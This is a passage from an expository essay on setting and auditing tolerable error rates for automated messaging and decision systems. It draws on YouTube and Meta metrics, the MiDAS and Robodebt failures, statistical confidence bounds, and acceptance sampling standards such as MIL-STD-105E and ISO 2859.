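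Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* puts the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos at 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. The later rate is close to the invented service's limit for major errors, but still amounts to 800,000 to 900,000 such views per billion. Before 2019 the company measured only the last 28 days of a quarter, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a drop this large is probably real.

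YouTube counts views, so a harmful video that a million people watch gets more weight than one that nobody opens. Each of the service's messages has one recipient, so the service can count messages. If it also published an automated answer on a web page, counting that answer's readers would be better.

The rate leaves out spam and livestreams, and the confidence interval doesn't allow for reviewers' mistakes. The rate also depends on YouTube's rules. It rose slightly after YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. When the measure was new, the NZ Herald pointed out that YouTube decides which videos break its rules, so the rate may fall if YouTube finds fewer violations, and that nobody outside the company audits the data.

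Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how a rate can move because the measurement changed. The estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and procedures for its reviewers. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. People produced hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of each hundred billion is 100 million. The rate is also a share of everything people posted, so a user whose post was removed would learn more from the share of removals that were wrong.

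Both companies report these figures without naming a rate that would be too high. A falling rate is evidence of improvement, but a reader can't tell from it whether the company considers the present level good enough, or what it would do if the rate doubled.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

Two government systems show what can happen when an organisation automates accusations without an effective limit on errors. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later reviewed the 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

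The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The computer had referred the other 22,589 to staff, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70%. An earlier review of some of the cases had found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

In most reversed cases, the agency concluded that it had overpaid someone who had not intended to commit fraud. An audit that checked only for an overpayment would therefore have passed many of these decisions, even though the files didn't support the separate claim of fraud, which carried a penalty.

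The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains what had gone wrong in the fraud determinations that the agency reversed. The agency was then about halfway through reviewing the cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to have earned wages every week, including the weeks in which they truthfully reported none. In another 5%, there had been no overpayment.

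Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared benefit recipients' reported income with their tax records. According to Services Australia, which now pays the benefits, some debts were calculated by averaging the tax office's figures where the two differed. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that for many people this meant spreading a year's income evenly over the year. If a person earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and received benefits in the second, the average would be $1,000 a fortnight. The person would seem to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. The annual total would be correct, but it wouldn't support a claim about any particular fortnight.

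The Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. A summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's findings records that in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. Some of these people may have owed money, but the averages couldn't show who or how much. Every debt that rested on averaging alone was therefore ungrounded, an error rate of 100%.

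A very small sample would have revealed errors this common. If 85% of findings are wrong, a random sample of ten has a more than 99.8% chance of containing at least five wrong ones. The Michigan agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, or about $470 per reversal. Even if refunds are the only cost of an error, Deming's rule justifies spending up to $400 to check each of the computer's findings.

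Both governments had warnings. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that Michigan's backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. A state audit found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But that audit appeared in February 2016, six months after the agency stopped letting the computer decide.

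Australia's Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against income averaging, and several oversight agencies held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Neither agency seems to have agreed in advance on an error rate at which someone had to stop the process, so officials could treat each successful appeal as a single case to correct. The procedures also made errors look rarer than they were. Michigan gave many people inadequate notice of the accusation, so they couldn't appeal in time. Appeals settled only 4,955 fraud cases, while 62,784 were never appealed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the government's figure or have a debt raised against them automatically, according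 to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia. Some couldn't respond because of disability or distress. An official who used complaints to count errors would have counted the cases of the people least able to complain as correct decisions.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which deal with these gaps. It called on officials to document the basis for the assumptions behind such schemes and to tell senior staff about important tribunal decisions. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. A limit rate would fit well with such auditing, but it protects people only if someone measures the actual rate from a random sample and has the authority to halt the system.

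### Objections to accepting any error rate

Critics of tolerable error rates worry that people will treat a limit as permission to err. If the service may make 1,000 major errors a month, a manager with 900 has little reason to look for improvements. British safety law addresses this by requiring employers to keep reducing a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the limit. HSE explains that in the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine, the court weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and gave their cost less weight the greater the risk.

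Death rates suggest that industries haven't treated HSE's limit as a quota. In 1999/2000 the risk of death in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was 1 in 12,984 a year, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. This is only modest evidence, though, because HSE based the limit on the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries could meet it easily.

The service could adopt a similar duty. Suppose engineers find a fault that causes 50 major errors a month, at $500 each. A repair that costs $10,000 pays for itself in under two weeks, and the managers should order it even if the total is well under 1,000. Refusing to set a limit wouldn't reduce the number of errors. An organisation that sends a million automated messages a month has already accepted some error rate, and nobody can hold it to a limit unless one is stated.

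Another objection is that totals hide harm concentrated on a few people. At the major limit, the service makes 12,000 errors a year. These could affect nearly 12,000 different people, or 1,000 people 12 times each, perhaps because the model misreads files with two surnames. The error rate is 0.1% in both cases, but in the second, those 1,000 people get a wrong message almost every month.

The average yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was 1 in 1,510,000, below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced a higher risk, so HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. HSE also applies somewhat different criteria to proposed schools, hospitals and old people's homes near hazardous sites than to ordinary housing. Robodebt had flags that should have excluded vulnerable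 people or given them more help, but staff applied them inconsistently and the flags often lapsed.

The best reply is to limit the risk to each recipient as well as the total risk, and to measure vulnerable groups separately. This takes more auditing, because each group needs its own sample. The auditors also have to think of the right groups beforehand. They would probably include language and disability, but might miss people with two surnames.

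The objection that some harms should never be traded against volume is harder to answer. If the critical limit stays at 1 in 100,000 while the service grows from 1 million to 10 million messages a month, the tolerated number of critical errors rises from 10 to 100 a month. The added convenience for millions of people does not help those harmed by the 90 additional errors.

The managers can keep the number of wrongful accusations they tolerate at 10, so that the limit rate falls to 1 in a million as the service grows. That seems right if the same people are getting more messages. If the service has taken on ten times as many people, each person's risk falls to a tenth of what it was, which is desirable but may cost more than the original recipients asked the service to spend. A fixed number still means accepting ten wrongful accusations, and some critics would reject any number above zero.

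For a few kinds of claim, they are probably right that the service shouldn't accept the trade. HSE's framework allows for this, and British law has banned some substances, such as the carcinogen 2-naphthylamine, because their risks are so hard to control. The invented service could stop the model from writing that someone has committed fraud or lost a right of appeal, and require a trained official to make and sign each of those decisions. It would still need to audit them. Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer in August 2015 and left them to trained staff, but in the cases it had already referred to staff, 44% of the findings were not upheld in the later review.

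## What a random sample shows about the error rate

A limit on errors is of little use unless the service can find out whether it keeps to it. The simplest evidence is a random sample with no errors in it, which has probability (1 − p)^n. To state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, auditors need a sample so large that this probability is at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

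n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.1%, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the auditors need 2,995 clean messages. The invented service's three limits require the following samples. Each message takes two minutes to read.

| Class | Limit rate | Clean messages needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| Major | 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| Critical | 0.001% | 299,572 | 10,000 hours |

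One reviewer could read the first two samples in a month. The third would take about 60 people, and a single critical error among its 299,572 messages would mean the sample could not show that critical errors are within the managers' limit of 10 a month. The auditors will also learn a little about critical errors from the 2,995 messages they read for major ones. If they find no critical errors there, they can rule out a critical rate above 0.1%, or 1,000 a month, which is 100 times the limit.

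### The rule of three

The upper bound after n clean messages is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of its examples, about contrast agents, which make organs easier to see on a scan. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent had caused none in its first 167. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because the upper bound on its risk is 3/167 = 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

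Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the same warning to surgeons who reported no deaths in a series of operations. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the 3/n rule for samples of more than 30. In smaller samples it overstates the bound. Richard Browne's letter in *Comments by Browne and Eddings and Reply* (2002) puts the excess at 7.8% for a sample of 20. For 2,995 messages the difference is about 0.2%. The exact bound after n clean messages is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), but Browne's letter gives the formula with 0.95 in place of 0.05, as Winkler pointed out in reply. For 3,000 clean messages, this error gives a bound of 0.0017%, almost sixty times too low. Anyone who programs the exact formula can catch this kind of mistake by comparing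 the result with 3/n.

Some software returns a higher bound for the same clean sample because it calculates a two-sided interval. The upper end of this interval, which the University of York describes, is the error rate at which a clean sample has a probability of 2.5% instead of 5%. It is about 3.7/n, so supporting the 0.1% limit takes 3,688 clean messages. Auditors who only want to know whether the rate is too high can use the one-sided bound, but they should say that they did.

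### When the sample contains errors

Suppose the auditors read 3,000 messages and find two major errors. The error rate in the sample is 0.067%, which is below the limit, but two errors could easily have come from a higher rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only 5%. For two errors, this means solving

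P(0 errors) + P(1 error) + P(2 errors) = 0.05

for p, where each term comes from the binomial formula. At p = 0.1%, the three terms add up to 42%, so a service exactly at the limit would often do this well. At p = 0.2097%, they are 0.18%, 1.16% and 3.66%, which add up to 5%. The upper bound is therefore about 0.21%, or 2,100 major errors a month. A spreadsheet can find it without trial and error, as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where k is the number of errors. The two-sided version runs from 0.008% to 0.24%.

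This sample is too small to show whether the service has exceeded the 0.1% limit. A larger sample can support the limit even if it contains errors, but it would need about 4,740 messages with one error or about 6,290 with two.

The auditors have to choose the sample size before they start reading. If they plan to read 2,995 messages, find one error, and then read on to 4,742 hoping to find no more, they give a bad service a second chance to pass. A service with an error rate exactly at the limit would pass one of the two tests 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Acceptance sampling plans allow a second sample but include it in the calculation from the start.

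Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound exact because it is calculated directly from binomial probabilities, so it holds at least 95% of the time whatever the true error rate. It often holds more than that, because errors come in whole numbers and no cut-off makes the chance of failure exactly 5% at every rate. The bound is therefore slightly higher than it would be without the guarantee.

### Why other formulas give such different answers

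Hoeffding's inequality is a common tool in computer science for relating a sample average to a true average. It states that the error rate in a sample of n falls short of the true rate by t or more with a probability of at most

exp(−2nt²)

To rule out a true rate of 0.1% with a clean sample, the auditors set this expression equal to 0.05 with t = 0.001 and solve for n. They get ln(20) / (2 × 0.001²), or about 1.5 million clean messages. That is 500 times as many as the exact bound requires, and more than the service sends in a month.

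Hoeffding's inequality requires such a large sample because it holds for any measurement between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the most variable one, a fair coin toss, which has a variance of 0.25. A yes-or-no label with an error rate of 0.1% has a variance of about 0.001, which is 250 times smaller. As a result, for an error rate p, the required sample size grows with 1/p² under Hoeffding's inequality but with 1/p under the exact bound.

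The Chernoff bound in its relative-entropy form takes the low variance into account. If q is the error rate in the sample and p is a higher true rate, the probability of a sample rate of q or less is at most exp(−n × D), where

D = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart the two rates are. If the sample contains no errors, q is 0, so the first term disappears and D is −ln(1 − p). The bound is then (1 − p)^n, as in the exact calculation, and the required sample is again 2,995. If the sample contains errors, the bound differs modestly from the exact result.

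The normal approximation fails in the opposite direction. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample error rate q, where the standard error is √(q(1 − q)/n). If the sample contains no errors, the standard error is zero and so is the upper bound, which would mean the service never makes errors, whether auditors checked 3,000 messages or three. This happens because the method assumes the number of errors follows a symmetrical bell curve. When auditors expect only a few errors, the real distribution is concentrated near zero and has a long tail to the right.

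| Method | Upper bound, 0 errors in 3,000 | Upper bound, 2 errors in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| Chernoff, relative entropy | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| Hoeffding | 2.23% | 2.30% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 0.14% |

The 0.14% in the last row is more dangerous than the 0% because it looks plausible. If the true rate were 0.14%, a sample of 3,000 would contain two or fewer errors about 19% of the time, so the auditors would be claiming far more confidence than they have.

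The exact binomial bound is the right choice for yes-or-no labels. Hoeffding's inequality is useful when auditors score each message on a scale, such as the share of its claims that are ungrounded, because the binomial formula doesn't apply to such scores.

### Checking a large part of the batch

The binomial formula slightly overstates the sample size for a finite batch, since every message the auditors read and clear leaves fewer places for errors to hide. The exact probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution. If a batch of N messages contains D errors, a sample of n drawn without replacement misses them all with probability

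P(0) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

Each error has probability 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample, and the approximation multiplies this probability across all D errors to get the chance that the sample contains none of them.

Suppose the month's 1,000,000 messages contain exactly 10 critical errors. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the chance of missing all 10, (1 − n/N)^10, must be 0.05, so 1 − n/N is 0.741 and n is about 259,000. This is 14% less than the 299,572 from the binomial formula, but still more than a quarter of all messages. A sample of this size contains on average only 2.6 of the 10 errors, and the other seven or so people keep their wrong message unless the auditors search the rest. If there were only one error, a 95% chance of finding it would require checking 950,000 messages.

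At the limit for major errors, the correction reduces the sample from 2,995 to 2,990, which isn't worth the trouble. The correction matters more to small organisations. An office that sends 1,000 letters and wants to rule out 10 errors needs to read 258 of them instead of 299.

The corrected figure applies only to the batch itself. An auditor drawing conclusions about the system that writes the messages, including future ones, should use the binomial formula, because the number of future messages is not fixed.

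### Using prior knowledge

A Bayesian analysis, unlike these bounds, uses what the auditors knew before they drew the sample. The auditors describe their earlier beliefs as a prior distribution over possible error rates, then use the sample to update it to a posterior distribution. Beta distributions make the arithmetic easy. A Beta(a, b) prior carries about as much information as an earlier sample of a + b messages with a errors. After k errors in n messages, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its 95th percentile is the Bayesian upper bound.

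Winkler and colleagues applied this to the contrast agent. They supposed that doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits these beliefs. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. But the prior alone put the bound at 0.75%. Much of the reassurance therefore comes from the belief that the new agent resembles the old one, and a doctor who doubts this has no reason to accept the 0.11% bound.

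Priors that are meant to be neutral can give different upper bounds on the error rate. A uniform prior, which treats all error rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives a bound of about 3/(n + 1) after n clean messages, almost the same as the rule of three. Statisticians also use Beta(0.5, 0.5) as a neutral prior. For 3,000 clean messages, the uniform prior gives a bound of 0.10% and Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives 0.064%. Winkler and colleagues show that with a Beta(a, a) prior, the bound after a clean sample can be as close to zero as one likes if a is small enough.

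They conclude that analysts should think hard about a realistic prior and report the whole posterior distribution. In their reply to the letters, they add that analysts should show how the result changes under other reasonable priors. This is good advice for a manager who has years of audits of a similar system and must decide whether to release a batch. But in a published audit, the organisation that chooses the prior may also benefit from a low bound, so readers should at least get the exact bound alongside the Bayesian one.

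Their strongest argument is that a cautious upper bound on a test's false-positive rate can lead people to underestimate the chance that a positive result is correct. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. If her parents had used the rule of three to estimate the test's false-positive rate (3/13,000, or 0.023%), they would have put the chance that she had the disorder at less than 2%. Using the average of the posterior distribution for that rate, 1 in 14,000, gives a chance of 5.3%.

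Bounds also become too pessimistic when people combine them, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the service writes equally often in ten languages, and the auditors read 300 clean messages in each. The upper bound for each language is 1%, so averaging the ten bounds gives 1% for the whole service. But the auditors have read 3,000 clean messages in all, which supports a bound of 0.1%. They should pool the samples before calculating the bound.

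### What 95% confidence does not mean

The confidence level is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, and an invented case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an organisation buys systems of two kinds, good ones with an error rate of 0.01% and bad ones with a rate of 1%, and nine out of ten on the market are bad. It tests one and finds 299 clean messages. A bad system achieves this 5.0% of the time and a good one 97.1% of the time. The probability that the system is bad is therefore

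(0.9 × 0.050) / (0.9 × 0.050 + 0.1 × 0.971) ≈ 31%

If only one system in ten were bad, a system with the same clean sample would have a 0.6% probability of being bad. The auditors would report the same confidence in both markets.

Multiplying the upper bound on the error rate by a million gives the largest number of errors that the auditors cannot rule out. It would be wrong to report this as the number that occurred, because the upper bound isn't an estimate of the error rate.

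The 95% confidence level also applies to each bound separately. If an organisation publishes a new bound every month, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve bounds is too low can be as high as 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

### A random sample of takedown requests

An audit of automated copyright complaints shows how much the choice of interval matters. In the United States, a copyright owner can ask a search engine to remove a link by naming a work and the page that allegedly copies it. Large owners hire firms whose software finds the pages and sends the requests. Each of these requests is an automated claim that a person can check by looking at the page.

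Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, studied the requests that reached Lumen, a public archive, between May and October 2013. They drew a random sample of 1,826 from 108,331,663 requests and examined it by hand with a team of law students. In 4.2% of the sample, the page clearly did not match the named work. For example, one request named songs by the artist Usher but pointed to a film called *The House of Usher*. In 28.4% of the sample, the reviewers saw some reason to question the request, such as an unclear description of the work or a possible case of fair use.

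The researchers attached the same margin of error, 2.29 percentage points either way, to every rate. It comes from the normal approximation for a rate of 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,826) = 2.29%

The margin of error is widest at a rate of 50%, so that margin is safe for a figure like 28.4%, but it is far too wide for rare errors. The last column below gives exact two-sided intervals, calculated from the whole numbers of requests closest to the published shares (519, 77 and 42).

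| Finding | Share of sample | With a margin of 2.29 points | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some reason to question the request | 28.4% | 26.1% to 30.7% | 26.4% to 30.6% |
| Page does not match the work | 4.2% | 1.9% to 6.5% | 3.3% to 5.2% |
| Complaint not about copyright | 2.3% | 0.0% to 4.6% | 1.7% to 3.1% |
| Apparent attack on a competitor | 0.05% (one request) | below 0% to 2.3% | 0.001% to 0.30% |

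For mismatched pages, Urban and colleagues report a range of 2 million to 7 million requests in the archive. The exact interval is about 3.6 million to 5.7 million, less than half as wide. They drew no conclusions about complaints unrelated to copyright, because the rates for the two kinds they found, 1.3% and 1%, were smaller than the margin of error. But the 42 such complaints in the sample are strong evidence that the archive holds at least 1.8 million, which they could have reported.

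Only one request in the sample was aimed at a competitor. That corresponds to between 1,500 and 330,000 requests in the archive, so we know from the sample that such abuse exists but almost nothing about how common it is.

### Random choice, correct labels and independence

An interval applies only to the population the auditors sampled. Of the requests in the archive, 99.8% concerned Google's web search, and Google did not deposit the requests it received for YouTube. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected to news reports that almost 30% "of all piracy takedown requests" are problematic. The objection is valid against those news reports but not against the study, which warned readers not to extend its results to all takedown requests.

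The formulas also treat every label as correct. The reviewers could not record details of the page for 26% of the sampled requests, because the page had disappeared or the material had been removed. They presumed these requests were valid unless they had other information. If all of them had pointed to the wrong page, the mismatch rate would have been about 30%, not 4.2%. That is very unlikely, but uncertainty about the labels, which a larger sample would not reduce, could still exceed the sampling error of about one percentage point. Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a clean sample. If the invented service's reviewers overlook one major error in five, 2,995 apparently clean messages support an upper limit of 0.125% on the major error rate, not 0.1%.

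The binomial formula requires independent draws. When auditors pick single messages at random from a finished batch, the random selection makes the draws independent, even if the errors in the batch are bunched together. Random selection doesn't ensure independence if they pick whole conversations or whole days, or if they apply this month's result to the next.

Urban and colleagues found an extreme case in a separate random sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, 70.2% of which were of questionable validity. One person, in a dispute over photographs of herself, had sent 52.9% of the requests in the sample, and all of hers were probably invalid. Among the remaining requests, 36.8% were questionable. The sample was large enough to measure the rate for those six months to within about two percentage points, but the rate for the next six months would depend mainly on whether she kept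 sending requests.

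## Acceptance sampling plans for batches and continuous streams

Auditors can use an upper bound on the error rate to rule out higher rates. Managers also have to decide whether to release a batch, and an acceptance sampling plan is a rule for making that decision from a sample. The simplest kind has two numbers, a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The auditors read n random messages and accept the batch if they find c errors or fewer.

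The invented service's limit rate for major errors is 0.1%, or 1,000 a month. Suppose its managers set the target rate at 0.02%, or 200 a month, and want the consumer's and producer's risks to be at most 5% each.

### The operating characteristic curve

A plan's operating characteristic curve shows the probability of accepting a batch at each possible error rate. Each point is a sum of binomial probabilities, one for each number of errors the plan allows. For a plan with n = 4,742 and c = 1, calculating the point at the target rate of 0.02% takes three steps.

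1. The probability of no errors is 0.9998^4,742 = 38.7%.
2. The probability of exactly one error is 4,742 × 0.0002 × 0.9998^4,741 = 36.7%.
3. The plan accepts the batch in either case, so the probability of acceptance is 75.5% (before rounding, the two terms are 38.73% and 36.74%).

The following table gives the results of the same calculation for other error rates and acceptance numbers. Each plan has the smallest sample that keeps the consumer's risk at 5%.

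| Error rate | c = 0, n = 2,995 | c = 1, n = 4,742 | c = 3, n = 7,752 | c = 4, n = 9,151 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74.1% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.02% (target) | 54.9% | 75.5% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 0.05% | 22.4% | 31.5% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| 0.1% (limit) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

All four plans protect recipients equally well at the limit, but they reject good batches at very different rates. With c = 0, a service that meets its target fails 45% of the time, or more than five months a year. Managers who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. With c = 4, the same service fails about once in two years.

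*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the smallest plan that meets both the consumer's and the producer's risk. Starting from c = 0, the search finds the smallest n that meets the consumer's risk and the largest n that meets the producer's risk, and raises c until some n meets both. With c = 3, the service needs to read at least 7,752 messages to reject bad batches but can read at most 6,832 before it rejects too many good ones, so no plan with c = 3 works. With c = 4, any sample from 9,151 to about 9,850 messages meets both risks. The smallest takes 305 hours to read, which is about a month's work for two people.

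A batch with an error rate of 0.05% passes this plan about half the time. Klie and colleagues call the range between the target and the limit the indifference zone, because the managers have not said which decision they want there. If the managers would be unhappy to accept a batch with a 0.05% error rate, they should lower the limit, which requires a larger sample.

### Double sampling

Auditors can often decide sooner if they take the sample in two parts. For the invented service, the following double plan keeps both risks just below 5%.

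1. Read 5,200 random messages. Accept the batch if there is at most one error, and reject it if there are five or more.
2. If there are two, three or four errors, read another 5,000.
3. Accept the batch if the two samples together contain at most four errors.

At the target rate, the auditors need the second sample in 27% of months, so they read an average of about 6,600 messages instead of 9,151. The saving is smaller in the indifference zone. At an error rate of about 0.06%, they need the second sample more than 60% of the time and read about 8,300 messages on average.

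The 5% consumer's risk already allows for the second sample. The drawback is that the workload varies. Reviewers must be available to check 5,000 extra messages, although in most months they won't need to.

### Full checking of rejected batches

In a rectifying plan, inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and replace the faulty ones. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, defines the average outgoing quality as the average across accepted batches and rejected ones that inspectors have cleaned up in this way. If N is the batch size, p the incoming error rate and P(accept) the probability of acceptance, the average outgoing error rate is

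p × P(accept) × (N − n) / N

The last factor accounts for the auditors also correcting the errors in the sample. For the plan with n = 9,151 and c = 4, an incoming rate of 0.02% becomes 0.019%, since almost every batch passes. An incoming rate of 0.1% becomes 0.005%, since the reviewers correct 95% of the batches. The average outgoing rate peaks at 0.028%, when the incoming rate is about 0.04%. This maximum is called the average outgoing quality limit. Whatever the model's error rate, recipients would get an average of no more than about 275 major errors a month.

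That figure applies over a long run of months. One bad batch in twenty still gets through with nearly 1,000 errors. The calculation also assumes that the service holds all its messages until the audit ends and that reviewers find every error. A service that holds letters for a week could use such a plan, but one that answers within seconds could not.

If every rejected batch must be read in full, false alarms also add a lot of work. For a batch of 1,000,000 messages, the average workload at the target rate is as follows:

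| Plan | Messages in the sample | Good batches rejected | Average messages read per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 2,995 | 45.1% | 452,000 |
| c = 1 | 4,742 | 24.5% | 249,000 |
| c = 3 | 7,752 | 7.2% | 79,000 |
| c = 4 | 9,151 | 3.9% | 47,000 |

The plan with the smallest sample requires almost ten times as much reading as the plan with the largest. Dodge and Romig's plans for telephone parts showed the same effect on a smaller scale.

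### The published standards

Most organisations take their plans from published tables. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the main tables to American military ones from the 1940s, which became MIL-STD-105A in 1950. The American National Standards Institute adopted a later version as Z1.4 in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it with minor changes as ISO 2859 in 1974. The military withdrew its standard in 1995.

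The current international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), or ISO 2859-1:2026, which replaced the 1999 edition in January. The current U.S. standard is still the American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003), or ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, which the society reaffirmed in 2018. Vandenbemden's April column, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), reports plans to revise Z1.4 to match the ISO text. The column treats the new ISO edition as unpublished, but ISO's catalogue lists it as published.

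These standards index their plans by the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average error rate that the buyer will tolerate over a continuing series of batches. The user looks up the batch size and the AQL to find the sample size n and the acceptance number c. Switching rules then make inspection stricter or looser depending on the supplier's recent record. MIL-STD-105E has the following rules.

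- **Normal to tightened:** inspectors switch to a stricter plan when they reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row.
- **Tightened to normal:** they return to the normal plan after accepting five batches in a row.
- **Normal to reduced:** they may use a smaller sample after accepting ten batches in a row with few enough defects in total, if production is steady.
- **Reduced to normal:** they return to the normal plan after a single rejection, or if production becomes irregular.
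- **Stop:** if they reject a total of five batches during a period of tightened inspection, they stop accepting batches under the standard until the supplier has corrected the cause.

Z1.4 kept these procedures but changed the rule for stopping. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows a similar scheme for the ISO standard, except that a supplier qualifies for reduced inspection with a running score of at least 30. The 2026 edition adds skip-lot sampling, in which some randomly chosen batches from suppliers with a consistently good record can be accepted without inspection.

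### Why an AQL does not protect recipients

A plan chosen for an AQL of 0.1% will usually accept batches with exactly that error rate and will often accept worse ones, which a manager who looks up the AQL may not expect. For example, a plan with n = 1,250 and c = 3 accepts 96% of batches with an error rate of 0.1%, so it suits a supplier who wants that AQL. But it also accepts 48% of batches at 0.3% and 13% at 0.5%. The probability of acceptance falls to 5% only when the error rate reaches 0.62%, or 6,200 major errors a month.

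The Z1.4 standard states that "The AQL alone does not describe the protection to the consumer for individual lots" and that the AQL applies only to a scheme with switching rules. Those rules are supposed to move a poor supplier onto tightened inspection and then out of the scheme, but this can be slow. Under MIL-STD-105E, inspectors have to reject at least two batches on normal inspection and five on tightened inspection before the rules stop the supplier. With monthly batches, that takes at least seven months.

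The rules also assume that rejection hurts the supplier. The stated purpose of the previous international edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), was to "induce a supplier through the economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" to keep its average quality up. Although a manufacturer loses money when its deliveries keep coming back, an office that rejects its own batch of messages may lose nothing if it sends them anyway.

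Someone who receives a wrong message this month gets no benefit from stricter sampling next month. The managers should therefore choose a plan by its acceptance probability at the limit rate, as in the first table above. For a single batch or a short series, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), part 2 of the same series, has plans indexed by the quality level that the buyer wants to reject. The tables may not go low enough for the service's critical-error limit of 10 per million (0.001%). MIL-STD-105E covers AQLs of 0.01% and above and warns against applying it to defect rates in the parts-per-million range.

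### What belongs in one batch

MIL-STD-105E requires a batch to contain items of one type, made "under essentially the same conditions, and at essentially the same time". ISO similarly restricts a series of batches to one producer using one production process. For messages from a language model, a change to any of the following should start a new batch:

- the model, including an update by the company that supplies it;
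- the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives with each file;
- the template that fixes a message's layout and standard sentences;
- the data source, such as a new case database or a new way of retrieving documents.

Suppose the service introduces a new template mid-month and uses it for 20,000 messages, 1% of which contain a major error. The rate for the other 980,000 messages stays at 0.02%, so the overall rate is 0.04%. The plan with c = 4 accepts the month's batch about 70% of the time, although the new template's error rate is ten times the limit. If the auditors treat the new template's messages as a separate batch and read 500 of them, they have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one major error.

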